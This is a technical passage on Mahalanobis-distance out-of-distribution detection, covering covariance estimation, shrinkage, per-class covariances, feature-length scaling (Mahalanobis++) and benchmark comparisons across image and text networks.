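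Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough held-out data in every class. Graf and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of labeled pixels even for the rarest class, although neighboring pixels are far from independent. If the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images are used as held-out data, each class has 100, and the standard error of its 5% false alarm rate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 classes and ten held-out images each, the 95th percentile for a class would be roughly its largest score, so a single threshold for all classes would be more reliable.

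## Estimating the covariance matrix

For the Mahalanobis score, the class means are much easier to estimate than the inverse of the shared covariance matrix Σ. With 512 features, the squared distance of a familiar input averages about 512, and estimating its class mean from 500 images adds only about 1. Errors in Σ⁻¹ can change the distance far more, and they are worst in the directions where the features vary least.

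### How inversion magnifies errors

The score multiplies the squared deviation along each eigenvector by a weight of 1/vⱼ, where vⱼ is the variance in that direction, so a small variance gives a large weight. Suppose two directions have true variances of 100 and 0.01, and both estimates are too low by 0.005. The first weight hardly changes, but the second doubles from 100 to 200. A familiar input that is two standard deviations (0.2) from the mean in the second direction then has 8 added to its score instead of 4.

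Sampling error affects small eigenvalues in this way. The eigenvectors of a sample covariance are the directions in which that particular sample varies most and least, so the largest eigenvalues come out too large and the smallest too small. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the size of the effect. For D independent features with variance 1 and n examples, the estimated eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(D/n))² to (1 + √(D/n))², although every true value is 1. For 512 features:

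| Examples | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Largest weight (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.94 | 12.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.2 |

### Parameters, examples and pooling

A covariance matrix for D features is symmetric, so it has D(D + 1)/2 free entries. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, that is about 2.1 million. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) note in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* that a class typically has only 1,000 to 5,000 examples. Even 5,000 examples provide only about five feature values per free entry.

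The covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse) when it is estimated from too few examples. The deviations of n examples from their mean span at most n − 1 directions. The estimated variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to these, and the Mahalanobis score would have to divide by it. The 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class are therefore too few for 512 features, and the roughly 1,280 images of an ImageNet class are too few for 2,048.

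Pooling the deviations of all K classes raises the maximum rank of the covariance estimate from N_c − 1 to N − K, which is 49,900 for CIFAR-100. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) justifies sharing one matrix by the shortage of examples per class. Sharing one matrix assumes that all classes have the same covariance.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix, using ImageNet features from a vision transformer. They measured the distance between the covariances of every pair of classes and compared the results with simulated classes that share one true covariance and differ only by sampling error. The distances were systematically larger for the real classes. Müller and Hein point to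 the length of the feature vectors as one strong sign that the assumption fails.

A pooled covariance matrix can also be singular. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that the 512 final features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a rank of only 85. Some features may not vary at all. Rippel and colleagues often could not divide ResNet features by their standard deviations, because the ReLU had set some features to zero for every defect-free image.

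### Simulated features in 2,000 dimensions

An invertible covariance matrix can still be a poor estimate. For Gaussian features, the training examples have an average squared distance of exactly D from the fitted mean, but new examples from the same distribution average D(n + 1)/(n − D − 2). With D = 2,000 features and n = 5,000 training examples, the two averages are 2,000 and 3,336. A threshold set on the training features would reject almost every new input from the same distribution.

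Maciejewski and colleagues observed this gap in simulations. The unsquared distances in this example average about 45 for training examples and 58 for new ones. The researchers concluded that the detector could recognize novel inputs only beyond a distance of about 62, or about 50 with 20,000 examples. Setting the threshold on held-out data removes the false alarms but not the noise that a bad covariance estimate adds to the ranking.

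To study the ranking, they shifted the mean of the novel data by 8 standard deviations in total and increased the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The difference between novel and familiar distances, measured by a t-statistic, rose from 39 to 154. The test sets apparently grew by the same factor, which accounts for most of that increase, because a t-statistic rises with the number of test examples even if the overlap stays the same. Converted to AUROC, the improvement is from about 71% to 75%. Even knowing the true covariance would give only about 76%, because the shift is small compared with the normal variation of 2,000 features.

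Estimation error made the Mahalanobis score fail in another of their simulations, which had two familiar classes with 1,000 training examples each. Its AUROC fell to about 50% at 2,000 features, where the pooled covariance matrix has a rank of at most 1,998 and is therefore singular. The AUROC of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 examples per class, the gap between the two scores was smaller.

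### Four ways to change the weights

The simplest remedies keep the estimated eigenvectors and replace the weight 1/vⱼ:

- Adding a constant C to the diagonal gives Σ + CI, where I is the identity matrix, and a weight of 1/(vⱼ + C).
- Shrinkage gives (1 − ρ)Σ + ρv̄I, where v̄ is the average variance, and a weight of 1/((1 − ρ)vⱼ + ρv̄).
- The pseudo-inverse keeps 1/vⱼ where vⱼ is positive and uses 0 where it is zero.
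- Dimension reduction keeps 1/vⱼ for the k largest variances and uses 0 for the rest.

Here are the weights for four directions with estimated variances of 10, 1, 0.001 and 0:

| Estimated variance | C = 0.1 | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Pseudo-inverse | Two directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

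The pseudo-inverse gives a very large weight to a direction with almost no variance but no weight to a direction with zero variance, so an input can differ from the training data in a zero-variance direction without changing its score. Rounding error may determine whether a direction gets a very large weight or none.

The constant C and shrinkage both limit the largest weight. C has to suit the scale of the features, because multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every variance by 100. As C grows, the ranking approaches that of plain Euclidean distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) uses this version of the score and calls its near-OOD performance "far from satisfactory".

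Shrinkage adapts to the scale by itself and leaves the total variance unchanged. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for ρ that minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix. With zᵢ for the deviation of example i from its mean and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries, it is

ρ = min(1, (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖zᵢzᵢᵀ − Σ‖² / ‖Σ − v̄I‖²).

The numerator estimates the sampling noise in Σ, and the denominator measures how far Σ is from having equal variance in all directions. The formula needs no novel examples, but it is designed to reduce the error in Σ rather than in Σ⁻¹, so the small eigenvalues have little influence on the choice of ρ. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applied it to Rippel and colleagues' detector and found that it had a limited effect on performance.

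### Shrinkage with very few examples

Shrinkage matters much more when examples are scarce. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of the covariance estimate on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to recognize what chatbot users want, using five sentences per class from the ROSTD dataset. With the same network, the AUROC rose from 85.0% when the covariance was computed from 60 sentences to 98.9% when it was computed from about 30,000. Most of the gain came with the first 400 sentences, when the matrix was still singular.

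A chatbot's developers would not have those extra sentences, so Talur and colleagues compared estimators that use only the five per class. One of them keeps the variance of each feature and sets all other entries of the matrix to zero. The AUROCs, averaged over 20 runs, were:

| Dataset | Training sentences | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal only | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
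| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

The benefit of shrinkage fell from 23.5 points with 15 sentences to half a point with 750, and it disappeared on CLINC150 with ten sentences per class. Choosing ρ with the Ledoit–Wolf formula did no better than fixing it at 0.1. On ROSTD, shrinkage closed about two thirds of the performance gap to a covariance estimated from 30,000 sentences.

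The diagonal estimate does almost as well here because 60 sentences are too few to estimate the correlations among 768 features well. But it misses any low-variance direction that combines several features. For example, if two features each vary widely but always rise together, their difference barely varies, and the diagonal matrix ignores this. On industrial photographs, Rippel and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 96.7% with the full matrix after shrinkage, 85.1% with the diagonal alone and 82.9% with Euclidean distance.

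### Discarding directions

*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) drops the directions of smallest variance. It keeps enough eigenvectors of the shared covariance to cover 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalue at the 95% mark is at least 1% of the largest one. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested this rule on three CLIP-type image encoders without fine-tuning them. The AUROCs below are averages over the three.

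| Familiar data | Near-OOD, full matrix | Near-OOD, reduced | Far-OOD, full matrix | Far-OOD, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 86.3% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| MIDOG (tumor cells) | 85.6% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The only large gain is on far-OOD data for ImageNet. On near-OOD data, the average FPR95 stayed at about 74%. Sampling error cannot explain the gain, because more than a million images are enough to estimate the covariance of the encoders' 512 to 768 features. These features seem to vary along the dropped directions for reasons unrelated to novelty, but in other networks those directions may be the useful ones. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found that some models need only a few leading directions while others need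 most of them.

Ndiour and colleagues compute a separate score from what dimension reduction discards. They project a feature vector onto the retained directions, map it back to the full space, and measure how far the result is from the original. This reconstruction error is large when an input departs from the training data in the discarded directions, even if its projection lands in the middle of a class. On final-layer features, it outperformed the full Mahalanobis score in all six of their comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.7 points of AUROC. However, they used a separate dataset of novel inputs to help choose the number of directions.

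### Contaminated training data

More data does not correct the error that mislabeled images introduce into the covariance estimate. Suppose 10% of the images labeled as class A really show class B, and the two class means are 10 apart in a direction where each class has a variance of 1. The estimated variance of class A in that direction rises to 10, and the direction's weight in the squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 1 to 0.1. Novel inputs that lie between the two classes then get distances that are far too small.

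The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator is designed for such cases. It searches for the fixed-size subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) applies MCD separately to the features of each class in a network trained with wrong labels, then pools the selected examples to estimate the shared covariance.

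The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator makes the small variances less reliable. It looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so halving the smallest eigenvalue reduces the determinant as much as halving the largest. MCD therefore tends to pick subsets that happen to vary even less in directions that already had little variance. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, MCD widened the gap between training and new examples, even with more than five examples per feature, and they advise against using it for high-dimensional data. Each subset must also contain more examples than there are features, since otherwise every determinant is zero.

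### A separate covariance for each class

If classes differ in shape, a separate matrix Σ_c for each should fit better. The distance alone is then no longer a fair comparison, because a widely spread class gives small distances everywhere. The Gaussian log-density corrects for this with the logarithm of the determinant, so the score becomes

S(x) = min_c [(h − μ_c)ᵀΣ_c⁻¹(h − μ_c) + log det Σ_c].

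For 512 features, doubling every variance of a class halves its distances but adds 512 × log 2, or about 355.

Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, compared a shared covariance, a covariance per class and a Gaussian mixture per class, which describes each class as several overlapping Gaussians. To avoid singular matrices, they first reduced the features to the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. The AUROCs for the last block of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 were:

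| Network | Novel data | Shared | Per class | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | 90.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50 | LSUN | 79.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 77.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet | LSUN | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Across all tests, including those with adversarial examples, using a separate covariance matrix for each class gained 1.5 points on the outermost of the three layers examined and 9.0 points on the innermost. Mixtures did no better overall, probably because they have even more parameters to estimate.

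Ndiour and colleagues found similarly uneven gains on final-layer features. After dimension reduction, per-class Gaussians beat the ordinary shared-covariance score by 7.5 points for a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN and by about 4.5 points in both tests of a network trained on SVHN. In the other three comparisons, their results ranged from 1.2 points worse to 0.4 points better.

Maciejewski and colleagues used no dimension reduction. They fitted four versions of the distance to 2,048 features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,664 features of a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100:

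| Familiar | Novel | Euclidean | Diagonal per class | Shared | Full per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

They conclude that no version is best in general. The shared covariance came last on both near-OOD pairs, 7.6 and 9.2 points behind Euclidean distance. It was estimated from 50,000 training images, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason.

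Linderman and colleagues propose a compromise between shared and separate matrices. Their model places a prior distribution, centered on the shared covariance Σ, on the covariance of each class. If S_c is the sample covariance of class c, the resulting estimate is roughly

Σ_c = (N_cS_c + mΣ)/(N_c + m).

This shrinks the estimates towards the shared matrix instead of towards equal variances. A very large m gives the shared covariance, and m = 0 gives separate ones. The model learns m from the training features by maximizing their likelihood. Linderman and colleagues found that full matrices could still overfit despite the prior, so they also developed a version with diagonal matrices.

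### Dynamic covariance calibration

The methods so far fix the matrix before any test input arrives. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust it for every input. They argue that unusual training examples inflate the covariance in some directions, so that novel inputs lying in those directions look familiar. Their method has four steps:

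1. Scale the input's feature vector to unit length, as was done for the training features, and call it f.
2. Project f onto the residual space, which consists of the eigenvectors of the shared covariance with the smallest eigenvalues. Call the projection r.
3. Replace Σ with Σ − rrᵀ.
4. Compute the distance to each class mean with the inverse of the new matrix, and keep the smallest.

Restricting the change to the residual space protects the directions in which the familiar data vary most. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the new squared distance to class c is

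(f − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ_c) + ((f − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹r)²/(1 − p), where p = rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

The adjustment makes the distance more sensitive in the direction of the input only if p is below 1. Guo and colleagues describe it as shrinking the covariance in that direction, but on ImageNet they measure p far above 1, where the second term is negative and the adjustment reduces the distance. For example, with two residual directions of variance 0.01 each, r = f = (0.5, 0) and μ_c = (0.3, 0.4), p is 25 and the squared distance falls from 20 to 15.8. The new matrix also has a negative eigenvalue, so it is not a covariance matrix, though Guo and colleagues prove a condition under which the squared distance still cannot be negative. The method may work because it removes variation that familiar and novel inputs share, which would fit their observation that the scores become less spread out.

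Scaling the features to unit length accounts for part of the seemingly large gains on mostly far-OOD data. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six novel datasets. The middle column gives results for scaled features and a fixed covariance that includes the differences between class means.

| Network and familiar data | Plain Mahalanobis | Scaled features, fixed covariance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
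| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.4% | 82.5% | 87.4% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 94.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |

Guo and colleagues did not report results for scaled features with a fixed within-class covariance, so it is unclear how much the dynamic step alone contributes. On three other ImageNet networks, the full method improved on the plain score by 1 point or less.

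For near-OOD data, they used a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over four pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The method raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8% and lowered its FPR95 from 73.3% to 62.5%. A simple nearest-neighbor detector still did much better, with an AUROC of 85.4% and an FPR95 of 48.0%. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted without labels. The method raised its AUROC from 84.7% to 85.5% and lowered its FPR95 from 50.0% to 44.9%.

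Inverting a new matrix for each input takes time proportional to D³, or about 2 milliseconds per image on the graphics card that Guo and colleagues used. Extracting the features takes most of the total time, so processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took only slightly longer than with the plain score (236 seconds compared with 222). The Sherman–Morrison formula would avoid the repeated inversion, since it needs only the inverse of the original Σ.

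## Feature length and departures from the Gaussian assumption

The Mahalanobis score can be unreliable on some networks even when the covariance matrix is well estimated. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from classes outside ImageNet, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 31.3% for one vision transformer, ViT-B16-augreg, and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B has the higher ImageNet accuracy (87.1% against 84.5%). The choice of pretraining dataset does not explain the gap, because both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labeled photographs, before fine-tuning on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain it either, because there are more than a million training images.

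Müller and Hein looked for the cause in the score's two assumptions, Gaussian classes and a shared covariance.

### The length of a Gaussian feature vector

The length of a feature vector h, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If h is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared length has

mean Σⱼ vⱼ + ‖μ‖² and variance 2 Σⱼ vⱼ² + 4 Σⱼ vⱼmⱼ²,

where vⱼ is the variance along eigenvector j and mⱼ is the coordinate of μ along it. When many directions contribute, the variation is small compared with the mean. Take 1,024 independent features, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all the vectors have lengths within a few percent of 45.

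Müller and Hein tested this prediction on SwinV2-B. They sampled features from the Gaussian fitted to each ImageNet class, and these varied little in length. The real training features varied much more in length, both within classes and between class averages, and the lengths had heavy tails. Lengths also varied widely in three other vision transformers with the same architecture as ViT-B16-augreg. Only ViT-B16-augreg had lengths close to the Gaussian prediction.

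### Testing the shape and the shared covariance

Müller and Hein also examined the features along individual directions. They subtracted the class mean from each training feature, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted the quantiles against those of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian data would fall on a straight line. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, departed strongly from the line at the ends, so extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The features of ViT-B16-augreg were again close to the line.

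For the second assumption, they measured how far the covariance Σ_c of each class departs from the shared Σ. In a random direction, the relative deviation of the class variance from the shared variance has an average square of

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (D(D + 2)), where A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_c − Σ)Σ^(−1/2)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaged over all classes, this came to 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for ViT-B16-augreg. Taking square roots, class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about 51% in the first network and 22% in the second. With roughly 1,280 images per class, sampling error would contribute only about 0.002 to either figure if the features were Gaussian.

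Differences in length between classes can produce such differences in variance. Suppose two equally common classes have the same spread of directions, but the feature vectors of class B are twice as long as those of class A. The variances of B are then four times as large, say 4 for B and 1 for A, and the shared variance is 2.5. With 1,024 features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is 410 for A and 1,638 for B. If each class is Gaussian, the threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar inputs is about 1,730. The detector therefore flags a novel input near class A only if its squared distance from that class's mean is more than four times the class's average.

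### Why short feature vectors pass

On SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that longer feature vectors clearly tended to get higher Mahalanobis scores, whether the image was familiar or novel. To isolate the effect, they multiplied the features of the novel images (NINCO) by a factor α and left the familiar features unchanged. At α = 2 the detector flagged every novel image, and at about α = 0.5 it accepted all of them as familiar. It still accepted them at α = 0, where all their feature vectors are zero.

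The formula for the squared distance shows how this can happen:

d_c(αh) = α² hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2α μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

For large α the first term dominates and the distance grows without limit. At α = 0 only the last term remains, so the zero vector counts as familiar if at least one class mean is close enough to the origin. This can happen even with perfectly Gaussian features. In the example with 1,024 features of mean 1 and variance 1, the zero vector has a squared distance of 1,024 from the class mean, which is exactly the average for familiar inputs and below the 95% threshold of about 1,100. The detector flags only distances that are too large, so an input closer to a class mean than any real image still counts as familiar. Unequal lengths make this worse by raising the threshold.

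The same effect explains some failures on very simple images. The NINCO dataset comes with 17 sets of synthetic images, including noise and plain-colored pictures, as basic tests that any detector should pass. An image with almost no variation tends to produce small activations throughout the network, and therefore a short feature vector, so a detector using the Mahalanobis score accepts it.

Feature length alone does not reliably indicate novelty. Earlier work had reported that novel images have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, but Müller and Hein found that natural images from NINCO often have longer ones. The images with short feature vectors were mostly synthetic.

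### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every training and test feature vector by its own length before the usual fitting and scoring, and has no settings to tune. All vectors then have length 1, so short ones no longer sit closer to the origin and each score depends only on direction. Vectors of length 1 cannot be exactly Gaussian, but high-dimensional Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length, so removing the variation in length can make the features closer to Gaussian. On SwinV2-B, scaling moved the quantile plots towards the straight line and lowered the average squared deviation of the class variances from 0.26 to 0.12.

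Mahalanobis++ also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the 95% setting, it rejected ImageNet test images from 728 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 634 for the plain score. With 50 test images per class and an equal 5% chance of rejecting each image, about 923 classes would have at least one false alarm, so scaling removed only part of the imbalance.

On NINCO, the FPR95 of SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the figure for ViT-B16-augreg without scaling.

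### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 publicly available networks and five datasets of novel inputs. The near-OOD datasets are NINCO and SSB-Hard, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O. The table gives the average FPR95 over all the networks. The ViM detector combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

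| Detector | All five datasets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% | 53.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% | 61.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% | 58.9% |

Scaling lowered the FPR95 on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on 30. The average gain was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. The plain score was nearly useless on that network, and scaling lowered its FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%.

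On SwinV2-B with NINCO, Mahalanobis++ did better than two other detectors that ignore feature length because it also weights each direction by the inverse of its variance. The nearest-neighbor detector, which also scales features to length 1, had an FPR95 of 57.2%, and a detector based on the cosine of the angle to each class had 45.9%.

Even with scaling, near-OOD detection remains poor on most networks, with an average FPR95 of 52.9%.

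### Networks that scaling does not help

Scaling raised the average FPR95 on three networks, including ViT-B16-augreg (from 25.7% to 28.3%) and the larger ViT-L16-augreg (from 21.0% to 23.9%). Both were trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths vary little before scaling and do not correlate with the score, so scaling has little to correct and may discard useful information.

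The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50. Scaling lowered its near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised its far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet-101 shows the same pattern, but its near-OOD gain was large enough to improve its average FPR95. On these networks, feature length seems to help detect images that differ plainly from the training data.

ViT-B16-augreg2 has the same architecture as ViT-B16-augreg and starts from the same ImageNet-21k weights. It differs only in its fine-tuning, which used a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but the plain Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 54.2% on it, more than twice that on ViT-B16-augreg. Architecture and pretraining data together therefore do not determine whether the plain score works. Müller and Hein leave open why the fine-tuning of ViT-B16-augreg produces features so close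 to the Gaussian model.

Their own measurements also show that unequal class variances are only part of the explanation. In this table, the deviation is the average squared relative deviation of the class variances, and FPR95 is averaged over the five datasets.

| Network | Deviation, original | Deviation, scaled | FPR95, original | FPR95, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
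| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |

Within each network except the first, scaling reduces both the deviation and the FPR95. Across networks, deviation and FPR95 are only weakly related. ConvNeXtV2-B has the second-largest deviation but the lowest FPR95 before scaling, while ViT-B16-augreg2 has a moderate deviation and by far the highest FPR95. A large deviation is therefore a reason to try scaling, but it does not show that the plain score will fail.

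### Noise and plain-color images

Müller and Hein counted a synthetic test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. Without scaling, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests on SwinV2-B, 5 on a ConvNeXtV2 network, and 14 on a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer. Scaling reduced all three counts to zero.

These three are among the more favorable cases. Of the 39 networks with published counts, 4 passed all 17 tests with the plain score and 19 did so with Mahalanobis++. ConvNeXt-B's failures fell only from 16 to 15, and DeiT3-B16's rose from 14 to 15. Of the 20 networks that still failed at least one test, 16 were trained only on ImageNet. A short feature vector is thus only one reason why such images are accepted as familiar, and on ConvNeXt-B the vector's direction also appears to resemble that of familiar images.

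### Predicting success from the familiar data

Janiak and colleagues searched for properties of the training features that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector will work. They settled on two.

The first, local intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the data occupy in the neighborhood of a point. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the number within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ. With r₁, …, r_k as the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate is

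m = 1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ log(r_k/rⱼ)].

For example, with four neighbors at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the average logarithm of the largest distance divided by each distance is 0.289, and its reciprocal, m, is about 3.5. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbors and averaged over the dataset.

The second property, the within-class spectral slope s, describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the shared covariance fall. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to their natural logarithms plotted against rank. If a network has 768 features and a slope of −0.01, the variance falls by a factor of about 2,000 from the first direction to the last.

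Across networks, a lower product m|s| was associated with better detection. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the fewer local directions the data occupy, the more compact the classes must be for novel inputs to stand out. This may be a reason to consider the two properties together, but it does not explain why a lower product should be better.

### A tunable version of the scaling

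Janiak and colleagues also generalized Mahalanobis++ by replacing each feature vector h with h/‖h‖^β, which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖h‖^(1 − β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. For two vectors of lengths 10 and 40, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio of the lengths from 4 to 2. A negative β increases the ratio, and β = 2 inverts it, making the longer vector the shorter one. The β with the lowest FPR95 varied widely between networks and novel datasets, and was sometimes negative.

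To choose β without novel images, they compute the product P(β) = m(β)|s(β)| on held-out ImageNet training images for a grid of values between −2 and 2. They average the values of P at the two ends of the grid, then pick the interior β whose P lies farthest from that average. This usually selects a maximum of P and occasionally a minimum, although a low product was the favorable sign in the comparison across networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between networks need not hold when β changes within one network. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on its results:

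| Network | β = 0 (plain) | β = 1 (Mahalanobis++) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 networks in the main test | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Average of all 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02-B without fine-tuning | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

All figures are FPR95 averaged over the same five novel datasets. Choosing β improved on Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points in the main test and 0.4 points over all 21 networks. It did better on 13 of those networks, equally well on two and worse on six. It was most useful on the two augreg networks, where it recovered the loss caused by scaling to length 1.

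A more elaborate version of the theory fits only moderately well. Janiak and colleagues write the squared distance as the squared length of the deviation from the class mean, multiplied by a factor that depends on the deviation's direction. Both parts vary between familiar inputs and partly offset each other. A formula based on local dimension and two descriptions of the eigenvalues is meant to track how much the logarithm of the score varies as β changes. The median rank correlation between the formula's values and the observed variation was about 0.54, and it differed greatly between networks.

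The two studies also report different results for the same publicly available weights. For ViT-B16-augreg, Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 25.7% with the plain score, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and 35.7%. The six-point difference in accuracy suggests that the two groups prepared the images differently. Both found that scaling hurts this network, by 2.6 and 3.0 points. For EVA02-L, scaling lowered the FPR95 from 19.7% to 17.7% in the first study but raised it from 37.0% to 37.8% in the second. Small gains from any choice of β are hard to interpret when a change in the experimental setup can shift the results this much.

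### Other datasets and training methods

Scaling also helped in Müller and Hein's tests on smaller images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it lowered the average FPR95 of eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%, and with CIFAR-10 it lowered the average of five networks from 33.8% to 24.5%. Mahalanobis++ had the best average in both tests.

In an independent check with more varied training, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors on networks trained with three objectives. They measured error with AUGRC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the inputs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of comparisons for VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and in 61% for fine-tuned vision transformers. But it was either the best detector or statistically indistinguishable from it in only 2 of 48 combinations of training method, familiar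 dataset and degree of novelty.

This differs from Müller and Hein's ranking partly because their CIFAR tests did not include two of the strongest detectors for clearly novel images on VGG-13. These were CTM, which compares features with class prototypes, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the decision boundaries.

The training objective also affects the plain Mahalanobis score. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 with Deep Gamblers, a loss that lets the network abstain, this score was among the best for some far-OOD data. With the other two objectives, CTM and fDBD performed best.

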